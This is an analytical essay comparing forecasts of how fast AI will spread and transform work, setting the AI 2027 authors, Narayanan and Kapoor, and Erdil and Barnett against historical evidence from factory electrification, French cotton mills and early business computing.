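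AI companies have advantages as users of AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, points out that they face little regulation, know the technology well and can use each new model immediately. The people who find a fault in an agent also work alongside the people who can fix it. AI companies still need new judgment, since a researcher who manages a team of agents has a different job and needs different ways of checking the work, but they can make such changes faster than a hospital can.

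The forecasts have moved in both directions. In 2025 the group gave median forecasts for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. It later focused on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
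|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

*AI 2027* is named for the year its writers thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander advised readers to treat it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had misreported the revisions to its forecasts.

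In August 2026 AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and added a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The group assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months and that the milestone corresponds to U = 20. The wait in months is then

d × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated U = 2 and d = 5, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. Different inputs change the result a good deal.

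| Speed-up today (U) | Doubling time (d) | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.04, the low end of a study by METR, which measures AI abilities | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months |

Neither the survey nor the study is a reliable starting point. Anthropic's staff were estimating their own speed-up, and AI Futures Project thinks they probably overestimated it. METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The formula also assumes that the doubling continues, and the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, though somebody might. When OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist also said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how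 AI is accelerating its own work*).

The research-first argument depends on the assumption that physical bottlenecks won't hold research back. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes chips, so programming twenty times faster need not make research twenty times faster. IFP, an American think tank, found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research in 2026 but much less understanding of how far it would speed up improvements in AI's abilities. The argument would fail if AI companies wrote software ten times faster for two years while their algorithms improved at the old rate.

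It would also need a second step, from the laboratory to everyone else. AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent AI could help its makers overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan replies that "self-improvement" covers very different achievements, from having AI generate thousands of small adjustments and keeping those that raise a score to replacing the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. He expects the near-term kind to improve qualities that developers can easily check, such as a model's speed and efficiency. A faster model would cut the insurer's bill but would not settle who is responsible for a wrong payment.

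### Broad automation of ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the research-first view is wrong about where AI's value lies. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimated that private research and development contributed 0.2 percentage points and public research about the same, so research accounted for about a fifth of the growth. Employers also spend roughly twenty times as much on all labour as on research staff. AI companies looking for revenue should therefore want to automate ordinary work.

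These figures are better evidence about revenue than about growth. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research, but it also takes about twenty times as many workers. By their numbers, an extra AI worker adds roughly four times as much to output in research as elsewhere. Most of that benefit goes to people other than the company paying for the research, which is one reason Erdil and Barnett expect businesses to put their agents elsewhere. An AI company that uses its own discoveries has a stronger incentive to put agents into research.

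Erdil and Barnett's argument about computing power challenges the research-first view more directly. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and say that a similar figure in AI research would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

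A standard production formula shows how much depends on this number. Suppose researchers and computing power count equally at the start, the supply of chips stays fixed, and AI provides unlimited researchers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Factories may be a poor guide, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is suggestive at best. Computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software had both been growing three- or fourfold a year, as one would expect if progress depended on experiments, but the similarity could be a coincidence.

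Erdil and Barnett also think that AI will be able to do most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's. They listed fourteen tasks of medical scientists and judged that pure reasoning was enough for only six. The rest required handling samples, operating equipment or directing studies. The example works better for medicine than for AI research, which doesn't involve preparing tissue samples. The quick success of coding agents and the slower progress of office agents are also evidence against their view, although writing code is only part of research.

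Automation on this scale would not fit existing routines, since a shop owner who replaced the staff with AI would have to rethink almost everything. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over tasks in disruptive waves over several years or even decades, before growth speeds up to perhaps ten times today's rate. In a 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu put human-level AI in 2045 or later but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. They had founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the prospect.

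The broad-automation argument depends on trust and liability. Wages show how much employers could save, but not how soon they will let an agent act without a person approving its work. If agents became as reliable as staff and most employers still required a person to sign off on every decision ten years later, the waves of automation would be much smaller than Erdil and Barnett expect. The argument would also be weaker if AI companies sped up their research several-fold on roughly the same chips while employment elsewhere barely changed.

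### Criticisms of the gradual view

AI Futures Project disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor list decisions that still rely on old statistical methods, but the list covers systems that cautious institutions buy after long negotiations. AI Futures Project calls this way of adopting technology a relic of the 2010s and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it.

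Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey with different results. Most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys clearly measured different things. Even the other survey's higher figure fits the claim that routine uses come first, because a doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT and asks what is missing still makes the decision. But that figure does show that such uses can spread without an institution's approval.

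Another dispute is over how fast AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the slow development of self-driving cars as a sign of future limits on that speed. AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the delay reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and that this can improve. Teenagers have had sixteen years of seeing and moving before their first lesson, but the comparison still shows that the history of self-driving cars doesn't set a fixed minimum time for learning other work.

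*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the comparison between AI and electricity, arguing that AI imitates human thought while earlier technologies assisted it. It proposes social media, search engines and smartphones, which all took off within years, as better precedents for the speed of adoption. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion and are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035. Most of its argument is about how much change AI will eventually bring, so it does little to weaken the claim that transformation comes late.

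The essay also argues that events are already disproving two of their predictions. These are that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when given personal information about them. Matching the best forecasters would not yet refute the first prediction, and winning debates doesn't test the second, because losing a debate doesn't harm the loser's interests.

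### Where the views part

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries slowly handing over tasks as they come to trust it. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade. There is therefore much less dispute that AI fitting existing routines spreads first than about how far AI demanding new judgment will lag behind it. The remaining disagreements are set out below, alongside the broad-automation view.

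| Point in dispute | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Erdil and Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will AI become able to do most jobs? | Through long use in the real world | Mainly through automated AI research | Through more computing power and steadily wider use |
| Will a shortage of chips stop AI research from accelerating? | Limits outside the technology matter more | It will slow the acceleration without preventing it | Probably, before a tenfold gain |
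| Whose adoption matters most? | Ordinary organisations' | AI companies', governments' and armed forces' | Employers' across the economy |
| Will people go on making the decisions? | Yes, if societies insist on it | Perhaps not, once AI surpasses the best people | Less and less, as AI overtakes people in nearly all work |
| How large will the change be, and when? | Like the Industrial Revolution, over decades | Larger than the Industrial Revolution, within about a decade | Growth up to ten times today's, after years or decades of disruption |

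The first row matters most for the length of the lag. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether companies can develop human-level AI in the lab, without learning from real-world use. If they can, an insurer might one day buy an agent that already knows how to spot a doubtful claim. If they can't, each new ability has to wait for organisations to use imperfect agents and correct them, so the same slow changes that delay diffusion also delay the technology.

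Adoption figures may not settle this soon. An insurer drafting letters with AI in 2028 would be consistent with every column of the table. The joint article predicted that early 2029 would look much like 2025, although Kokotajlo has since brought forward his forecast for automated coding. It also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in 2029, which was too cautious, since an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry by 2026. A better guide would be whether AI companies' algorithms improve much faster than their supply of chips grows, and whether employers outside those companies start letting agents make decisions without reviewing each one.

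## What electric motors and cotton mills show

Narayanan and Kapoor base part of their forecast that AI will take decades to spread on the electrification of American factories. Economic historians have established which uses of electricity came first, how long the others took and what delayed them. They have also studied the French cotton mills of the early nineteenth century, whose owners had to reorganise the work before they could use most of the new machines.

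### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-driven factory, a single engine usually powered every machine. It turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts passed the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines below. An operator started a lathe by pulling a lever that engaged a clutch or shifted a belt. The shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Workers spent a lot of time tightening belts and filling oilers, and a large plant had thousands of oilers. When the engine or a line shaft broke down, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

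The shafts also determined the layout. Machines stood in rows parallel to them, regardless of the order of the work, and belts ran between floors through holes that let fire spread. Owners had kept this arrangement when they replaced water wheels with steam engines.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces three ways in which American manufacturers then used electricity.

| Method | What each motor turned | What changed in the factory | When it prevailed |
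|---|---|---|---|
| Electric line shaft drive | The old shafts | Only the source of power | Until the mid-1890s |
| Group drive | A short shaft serving one group of machines | Departments could stand apart and run separately | Late 1890s to about 1920 |
| Unit drive | A single machine | Machines could stand anywhere | From the 1920s |

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and for about a decade most of them treated a motor as a substitute for an engine. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, was typical. In 1895 it ran motors on electricity from a dam upriver. The motors sat in the basement next to the engines they had replaced and turned the existing shafts, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The looms, belts and pulleys upstairs stayed as they were.

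By 1892 General Electric had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting at its own works in Schenectady, New York, or about 120 feet each, and it could stop the shafts in any shop that was idle. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, removed the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, move one machine without interrupting the others, run cranes overhead and light the floor properly.

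Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These shares include motors that turned old shafts as well as motors mounted on new machines. Nobody collected full figures on how factories distributed their power, so Devine dated unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, from indirect evidence. Engineers still recommended group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, for many purposes in 1926, and a 1928 textbook described only a trend toward building motors into machine tools.

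The motor capacity that factories installed also suggests that owners were switching to unit drive, with a motor on every machine, in the 1920s. Ten lathes that each sometimes need 5 horsepower require 50 horsepower of motors under unit drive. Because they rarely all work hard at once, a single shared motor of 7 to 10 horsepower could run them as a group. Horsepower per unit of capital in American manufacturing barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by more than a third in the 1920s.

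### What a motor saved and what a new layout earned

An owner who changed from steam-driven shafts to group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. Fuel accounted for only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving as a share of total cost ranged from

20% × 0.5% = 0.1% to 25% × 3% = 0.75%

A factory with costs of $100,000 a year would have saved between $100 and $750, and the owner had to buy the motors and wiring first.

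Reorganising the work promised far more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Suppose that materials made up half of a factory's costs and that the other half stayed fixed as output grew. The cost of each unit would then fall by

0.5 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 8.3%

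if output rose by 20%, and by 11.5% if it rose by 30%. Even the smaller figure is eleven times the largest coal saving.

The reports are weak evidence for the size of the gain. They were manufacturers' own estimates, presented at engineering meetings, and owners with disappointing results had less reason to report them. Crocker was also describing electric driving in general, whereas Devine attributes the gain to unit drive, which few factories used in 1901. But even a 2% rise in output, a tenth of the lower estimate, would have cut the cost per unit by about 1%, more than the best coal saving.

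Part of the reason for the delay is that an owner who kept the old layout could expect to gain less than 1% from electricity, while gaining 8% required rearranging or rebuilding the factory. Many manufacturers also didn't know at first that the larger gain was possible. Salesmen promised savings on coal, and an engineer at the motor maker Crocker-Wheeler recalled that customers who bought for that reason then discovered other savings nobody had promised. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works eventually concluded that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the belts.

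This sequence supports the claim that uses fitting existing routines spread first. The modest use of electricity came first partly because buyers could work out its value in advance, and some of them learned what else electricity could do only after they had it in the building. An insurer that uses AI to draft letters may likewise learn which kinds of claim the AI understands well, though it would learn little about fraud that way.

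### Old factories and new ones

People building from scratch followed this order much less regularly. In 1893 the owners of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, needed to bring power across a canal from the river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske each proposed large motors that would turn ordinary line shafts. General Electric proposed seventeen ceiling-mounted 65-horsepower motors, each driving a group of machines. This would leave the floor clear, reduce the dirt in the air and avoid sparks in a mill full of lint. The owners accepted General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive.

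Other newcomers followed within a few years. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut in 1897 with its shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts. The country's largest nut and bolt maker used group drive at a plant near Niagara Falls, where hydroelectric power was cheap. Meanwhile, owners of older factories were still attaching motors to their existing shafts, and a shoe factory in Maine ran that way until 1962.

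The claim that technology spreads first where it fits existing routines holds for a typical old factory but not for the whole economy at any one date. The first factories designed around motors appeared only about ten years after the first motor was installed in a factory. How owners first used motors depended partly on what they had already built.

In an essay comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer, the economic historian Paul David made this the centre of his explanation for the delay. David and Wright (2003) write in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Devine similarly found that few manufacturers would write off their equipment early, and that electricity companies had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings.

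An invented example shows why this was sensible. A working factory, already paid for, makes a product for 90 cents a unit, of which 40 cents are wages. A new electric factory would make it for 80 cents, of which 32 are wages, but interest and wear on any new building add 15 cents a unit, bringing the total to 95 cents.

| Who is deciding | Cost with the old layout | Cost with the electric layout | Cheaper choice |
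|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the working factory | 90 | 95 | Old |
| Newcomer who has to build anyway | 105 | 95 | Electric |
| Owner, once a new building costs 9 cents a unit | 90 | 89 | Electric |
| Owner, once wages have risen by 70% | 118 | 117.4 | Electric |

The owner of an old factory and a newcomer can agree about the merits of electricity and still make opposite choices. The owner's choice changes when buildings become cheaper to finance, labour becomes more expensive or the old factory wears out.

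A firm founded today around AI agents is in the newcomer's position. An established insurer already has trained adjusters, contracts and software that work, so settling claims with AI saves it money only if the full cost, including setup, is less than the cost of running its current system. The comparison with factories is loose, because an insurer can convert one type of claim at a time. A factory owner with line shafts had fewer ways to convert partially, although group drive was one.

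### Why productivity jumped in the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which compares output with labour and capital combined, grew by about 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. The electric share of driving capacity rose by about 28 percentage points in the first decade and 25 in the second, so factories acquired motors at a similar pace in both. If replacing steam had been enough to raise productivity, the first decade should have shown a large gain too. The difference fits the view that the benefits came from new factory layouts, which spread mainly in the 1920s.

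The First World War complicates this comparison, because it may have held back investment and left more to catch up on afterwards. David and Wright also think that technology alone can't explain the jump, and they describe several changes that came together:

- Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, and factories increasingly bought power instead of generating it.
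- Conditions in the 1920s favoured investment, so firms built many new plants and could choose unit drive for them.
- Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it by law. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, and employers began to hire more selectively and keep workers longer.

Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to causes that affected nearly all manufacturers. Industries that electrified more also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. This is decent evidence that electricity mattered, but it doesn't separate electricity's effect from that of better-paid, steadier workers. David and Wright argue that the two reinforced each other, since a fast, continuous production line gave employers more reason to want reliable workers.

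The case supports the lag claim, although the length of the lag depends on the starting point. Unit drive spread in the 1920s, about forty years after the first motors in 1883 and about thirty years after the mid-1890s, when manufacturers were already building factories around group drive. Measured from the arrival of cheap utility power, the lag was closer to ten years. The first two figures include years in which factory owners were waiting for others. In 1901 toolmakers generally didn't build machines for direct connection to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Some utilities tried to speed adoption. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work free.

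The forty-year estimate of how long organisations need to change therefore includes a good deal of waiting for power stations and machine tools. AI companies can help customers as Detroit Edison did, and most customers already have the equipment. The ten years after cheap power arrived are probably a better guide to how long reorganisation takes once the equipment is ready, but they were also unusually good years for building new factories.

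### Britain and Japan

David and Wright looked at two other countries to see whether the pattern appeared outside the United States. In all three countries, manufacturing productivity grew faster for a period as electricity spread through factories.

| Country | Earlier growth in total factor productivity, per year | Growth during the surge, per year | Later growth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–1919) | 5.3% (1919–1929) | Just under 2% (1929–1937) |
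| Japan | 2.2% (1908–1920) | 4.3% (1920–1930) | 2.2% (1930–1938) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) | – |

The British surge is surprising because the country was losing export markets and had an overvalued currency for much of the 1920s. It came later than the American one because British electricity supply was fragmented. Parliament set up a central electricity board only in 1926, and the board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. British factories then caught up fast and were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright argue that this happened because a follower can adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

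According to the economist Ryoshin Minami, whose work David and Wright draw on, by 1930 Japanese manufacturing had used borrowed technology to move more completely to electric power than American manufacturing had. Steam engines had been too expensive for many small weaving workshops, which went from hand looms to power looms once they could buy small electric motors. Japanese match factories survived competition from larger firms by installing German machines that ran on such motors. But Japan's larger cotton-spinning mills went through group drive before unit drive, much as American factories did.

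The Japanese workshops are evidence against the claim that a technology always fits into existing routines before it changes them. They had hardly any powered routines for a motor to fit into, so they mechanised and changed how they worked at the same time as they adopted electricity. How much they gained is less certain. Minami's estimates put Japan's fastest productivity growth in the 1920s, but an older set of estimates puts growth in that decade below that of the surrounding years.

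Britain's experience also shows that a technology can spread quickly without bringing the same benefits everywhere. British factories electrified quickly once they could, but their productivity never grew as fast as American productivity did in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American employers had more practice adapting to high wages and could hire many more high-school graduates. These recruits hadn't learned to operate electric machinery at school, but they could follow instructions and adjust to new tasks. In Britain, apprenticeship was declining and no comparable training replaced it.

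These comparisons weaken the lag claim for organisations that adopt a technology later and can copy an established method. But David and Wright warn against using the history of the dynamo to predict dates. A technology's path depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made, and similar curves in two periods may be a coincidence.

### Trial and error in French cotton mills

Unlike electric motors, most spinning machines offered no easy first step. Before mechanisation, women spun cotton at home on a wheel, one thread at a time, for a merchant who supplied the cotton and collected the yarn. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors developed machines that spun many threads at once. Most needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to build factories and bring the workers there.

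Nobody had standard answers to the problems that followed. Owners had to choose a floor plan, carry power to every storey and stop the machines' vibration from shaking the walls apart. They also had to work out how to pay people whose output depended on everyone else on the line. Few founders had experience that helped. In one sample of 148 French establishments, 62.5% of the owners were traders, bankers or commercial employees.

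*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares cotton spinning with metallurgy and paper milling, using records of individual plants from government surveys around 1800 and from the manufacturing census that France began in 1839. Metallurgy and paper milling also received new technology from Britain in these years, but they had been organised in plants for centuries. Ironmasters could switch from charcoal to coal by altering or replacing furnaces, and paper makers could install a machine that formed the sheets while keeping most of their buildings. In the terms used for AI, these changes were routine-compatible, while mechanised spinning was a redesign.

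| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early survey | 1806, 340 plants | 1811, 470 plants | 1794, 520 plants |
| Plants in the later census | 528 | 896 | 347 |
| Growth in output per worker | 82% | 68% | 33% |
| Average growth per year | 2.42% | 2.35% | 0.72% |
| Early plants that survived to the census | 5% | 37.7% | 11.8% |

The growth figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. The 82% figure for cotton mills means that output per worker multiplied by about 2.3 (e^0.82). Output per worker roughly doubled in metallurgy and rose by about 39% in paper. The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are a fairer comparison, and by that measure metallurgy nearly matched cotton. Every mill in the survey had already mechanised, so the spinning figure leaves out the enormous gain from replacing the spinning wheel.

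The industries differed more in which plants' productivity grew fastest. In 1806, a cotton mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840, the ratio was 3.2, because productivity grew by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile and only 1% at the 90th. In metallurgy and paper milling, the most and least productive plants improved at roughly similar rates.

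Most of the worst cotton mills closed rather than improved, and better ones opened. Only one early mill in twenty survived to the census. The comparison with paper is slightly unfair because the paper plants were surveyed twelve years earlier and had longer to fail, but that makes the low survival of cotton mills more striking. The mills' average productivity had started low because many owners had arranged them badly, not because of the uncounted investment behind the J-curve.

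Juhász and colleagues offer evidence that the owners were learning more about organisation than about the machines. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, and the advantage remained after adjusting for size, spindles per worker and type of machine. If experience with the machines had mattered most, the older mills should have been ahead. By 1840, younger mills were no longer more productive.

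Floor plans for 59 mills show the same pattern. Mills founded before 1820 had up to seven storeys, and their shapes ranged from square to ten times as long as they were wide. Later owners settled on about three storeys and a length about twice the width. In 1806, mills close to a highly productive mill were much more productive, which suggests that owners copied their neighbours. The link was far weaker in the other industries, and it had almost disappeared from cotton by 1840.

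This evidence is observational. The floor plans come mostly from larger mills whose records survived, and the three industries may differ in many ways besides their need to reorganise. The pattern held when the researchers checked whether wars, trade protection, market access, mill size or yarn quality could explain it. They found reorganisation the most convincing explanation, but don't claim to have ruled out all others.

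The study doesn't directly test the claim that technology spreads first where it fits existing routines. It measures how productive mills were after they adopted mechanised spinning, and its data don't include home spinners. It therefore can't show how quickly machines replaced the spinning wheel, or whether merchants first tried some easier use of them. The spinning jenny, the oldest of the machines, could in principle run in a small workshop, and 76 of the mills in 1806 used it, but the survey doesn't record how its use spread over time.

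The lag claim has more support, at least if it concerns benefits. French mills took three decades to reach their potential after adopting the machines, and in Britain, where the machines originated, mill design became standard only around 1830. Juhász and colleagues also infer that an owner who understood the risks had a reason to delay adopting the machines, because those who built later could copy better designs. They base this on how the mills fared and did not observe anyone deciding to wait, and the number of mills still grew from 340 to 528.

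How much of this applies to AI depends on how easily an organisation can undo a mistake. A mill owner with the wrong floor plan was stuck with it, so the industry learned largely through closures. An insurer that sets its payment limit too high can lower it the next morning. But if it dismisses its adjusters and then finds that the AI misses fraud, it can't restore their experience as quickly, and a rival that kept some of its adjusters may do better.

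## What computers and telephone switching show

Life insurers faced a version of the invented insurer's choice in the 1940s, when they first considered buying computers. *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* (Yates, 1993) traces that choice through company records. Paperwork was most of what a life insurer produced, and American insurers had sorted and added up their records with punched-card machines since the 1890s, so a computer could fit into routines that were already mechanised. Insurers also needed help with a growing workload. Between 1948 and 1953, the number of policies rose by more than 24% and the industry's workforce grew by almost 14%.

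### Choosing a first job for the computer

Edmund Berkeley, a mathematician at the insurer Prudential, had worked on an early calculating machine while in the navy during the war. Back at Prudential in 1946, he held sixty meetings in five months about how insurers could use such machines. He considered using them for actuaries' complicated estimates of deaths and costs, but came to favour bulk paperwork such as premium billing. In 1947 Prudential agreed to help pay for developing the Univac, which became one of the first computers sold to businesses. The maker kept missing its deadlines, and Remington Rand, after buying the firm, forced Prudential to give up its underpriced order.

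The Society of Actuaries set up a committee in 1948 with members from Metropolitan Life, Connecticut Mutual and Equitable. The committee spent four years looking for the best use of a computer.

| Possible use | The committee's judgment |
|---|---|
| Studies of death rates and finances | Too little work to keep a computer busy or pay for it |
| Working out payments after a death | Too few cases, and the machines couldn't store enough reference tables |
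| One electronic file of every policy | Finding a policy on tape took too long, and courts might reject records that nobody could see |
| Premium billing | Enough volume to pay for the machine, so the committee chose it |

Billing was split among departments and included working out dividends and loan payments as well as sending notices. The committee advised insurers to give the computer the whole job. Its plan replaced ten card files with three cards for each policy, two of them punched and the third a typed payment history that any clerk could read. John Finelli, a committee member from Metropolitan Life, argued that insurers could save a good deal without giving up readable records. Keeping punched cards also meant that a company didn't have to depend entirely on a new and unreliable machine.

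Yates concludes that much of the gain came from merging the files before any computing began. The committee's own trials also suggest this. The committee first worked out its procedures on a very large IBM machine, then found that a much smaller and cheaper one did nearly as well. Insurers could presumably have merged some of those files years earlier, but the prospect of a computer made them look at the whole job.

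The plan was part substitution and part redesign. Customers would receive the same bills and clerks could still check the record by eye, but departments that had kept separate files would have to share them.

### The first two buyers

Metropolitan Life and Franklin Life were the first insurers to receive a Univac, and they used it very differently.

| | Metropolitan Life | Franklin Life |
|---|---|---|
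| Delivery | Spring 1954 | December 1954 |
| Size | 44.5 million policies | About 1% as many |
| Main reason to buy | A chronic shortage of clerks | Very fast growth, and a wish to put off a new building |
| First uses | Actuarial statistics | Billing, premium accounts, dividends, agents' commissions and a yearly valuation |
| Records | Kept punched-card copies | Merged twelve files into two, on tape alone |
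| Expected time to recover the cost | Four years | Four years |

Metropolitan's staff had led the committee, yet the company began with the kind of work the committee had rejected. Finelli gave several reasons. Policyholders wouldn't notice if the statistics came late, and the existing punched-card process was so efficient that beating it would be a severe test. The company also wanted to learn the risks of keeping records on tape before it merged any procedures. It could be this cautious because it was so large that even this minor part of its work used punched-card equipment that cost $225,000 a year to rent. In 1956 it acquired two more Univacs, one of them for billing.

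Franklin couldn't justify such an expensive machine with one job, so it had to combine many and redesign its work at once, while the larger company started by replacing a single process. The next two buyers followed a similar pattern. John Hancock, a very large insurer, began with billing alone, and the mid-sized Pacific Mutual adopted something close to the committee's plan. Four companies are a small sample, but a British insurance manager described the same difference between large and small American insurers in 1963.

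Franklin's example is evidence against a simple rule that substitution comes first, but the reason may not apply to AI. A Univac cost far too much to use for one small task. Companies usually pay for AI by use or per employee, so a small insurer can draft letters with it cheaply and never feel pressure to reorganise. In this respect, AI may follow the expected order more closely than early computers did.

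Most insurers took an easier path than these two. IBM's 650, a smaller computer that worked with punched cards, rented from $3,250 a month. At a 1956 insurance conference, seventeen papers covered uses of the 650 and two covered the Univac. Early users nearly always moved existing punched-card jobs to the computer or combined several of them. A 1964 industry survey found that premium notices were still the most common use, but by then insurers more often ran them together with related jobs than separately.

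The evidence from life insurers thus supports the claim that, for the typical firm, technology that fits existing routines spreads first. It also suggests a lag of about ten years between the first computer deliveries and widespread merging of jobs. During that time billing ran better, but the business changed little. At insurers with computers, office staff growth slowed from 4.2% to 2.4% a year between 1954 and 1964, but the number of clerks didn't fall.

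### Why complex organisations moved last

By the late 1980s, most large organisations ran their main systems on mainframes, central computers that did all the processing while employees typed at simple terminals. People complained that these systems were hard to use and harder to change. Client/server computing instead divided the work between personal computers on people's desks (the clients) and shared machines that stored the data (the servers). The trade press expected mainframes to disappear quickly.

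Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested that expectation with annual surveys of 12,545 American workplaces that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all such workplaces. By the end of 1994, at least 60% had bought some equipment that could act as a server, but only about 15% had removed their last mainframe. Both shares may be somewhat higher, because some workplaces dropped out of the survey. Under a stricter definition of a server, the first share falls to 42%. Bresnahan and Greenstein couldn't observe the switch directly, so they inferred it from the machines each workplace owned.

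They then compared several explanations for who moved early and who moved late.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complex organisations gain most from easier systems | They move first | They moved last |
| Small computers suit small users | Small workplaces move first | Size had no clear effect |
| Suppliers such as IBM trap their customers | Customers with close ties start late and finish late | They started later, with little sign that they finished later |
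| Computing departments resist, to protect their position | Workplaces that write their own software start late and finish late | They started later where systems were complex, but finished no later |
| Users have to reinvent their work around the new system | Complex workplaces start last and finish last | Broadly correct, with stronger evidence about starting |

The last explanation is co-invention, the work users had to do to make a new system useful. Besides installing a server, which was easier, they had to decide how to use the system's output, and this could change people's jobs, who reported to whom and how the organisation dealt with customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that co-invention is slower than invention because knowledge about organising work is much less systematic than the science engineers share, and because its results are harder to reuse. A chip maker can sell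 one design millions of times, but a bank's new way of handling loans may suit no other bank.

Workplaces that used computers for scientific calculation had the simplest organisations and moved first. Oil, chemical and electronics companies were early, and banks, insurers and state governments were late. If a quarter of a workplace's main programs were scientific, its expected wait before starting was about 13% shorter than if those programs had been basic system software. It was more than 25% shorter than at workplaces that ran standard business software or wrote complex systems themselves.

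These differences are modest. A 25% longer wait turns eight years into ten, a delay of two years rather than decades. However, the surveys covered only the first six years of the switch, and the workplaces still running mainframes in 1994 may have included the hardest cases.

The order of adoption also affected how much late movers could learn. French mill owners could copy a productive neighbour's floor plan because the neighbour had the same problem. But a bank that watched an oil company's engineers change systems learned little about moving a network of cash machines. If software companies are the first to reorganise around AI, hospitals may also learn little from them.

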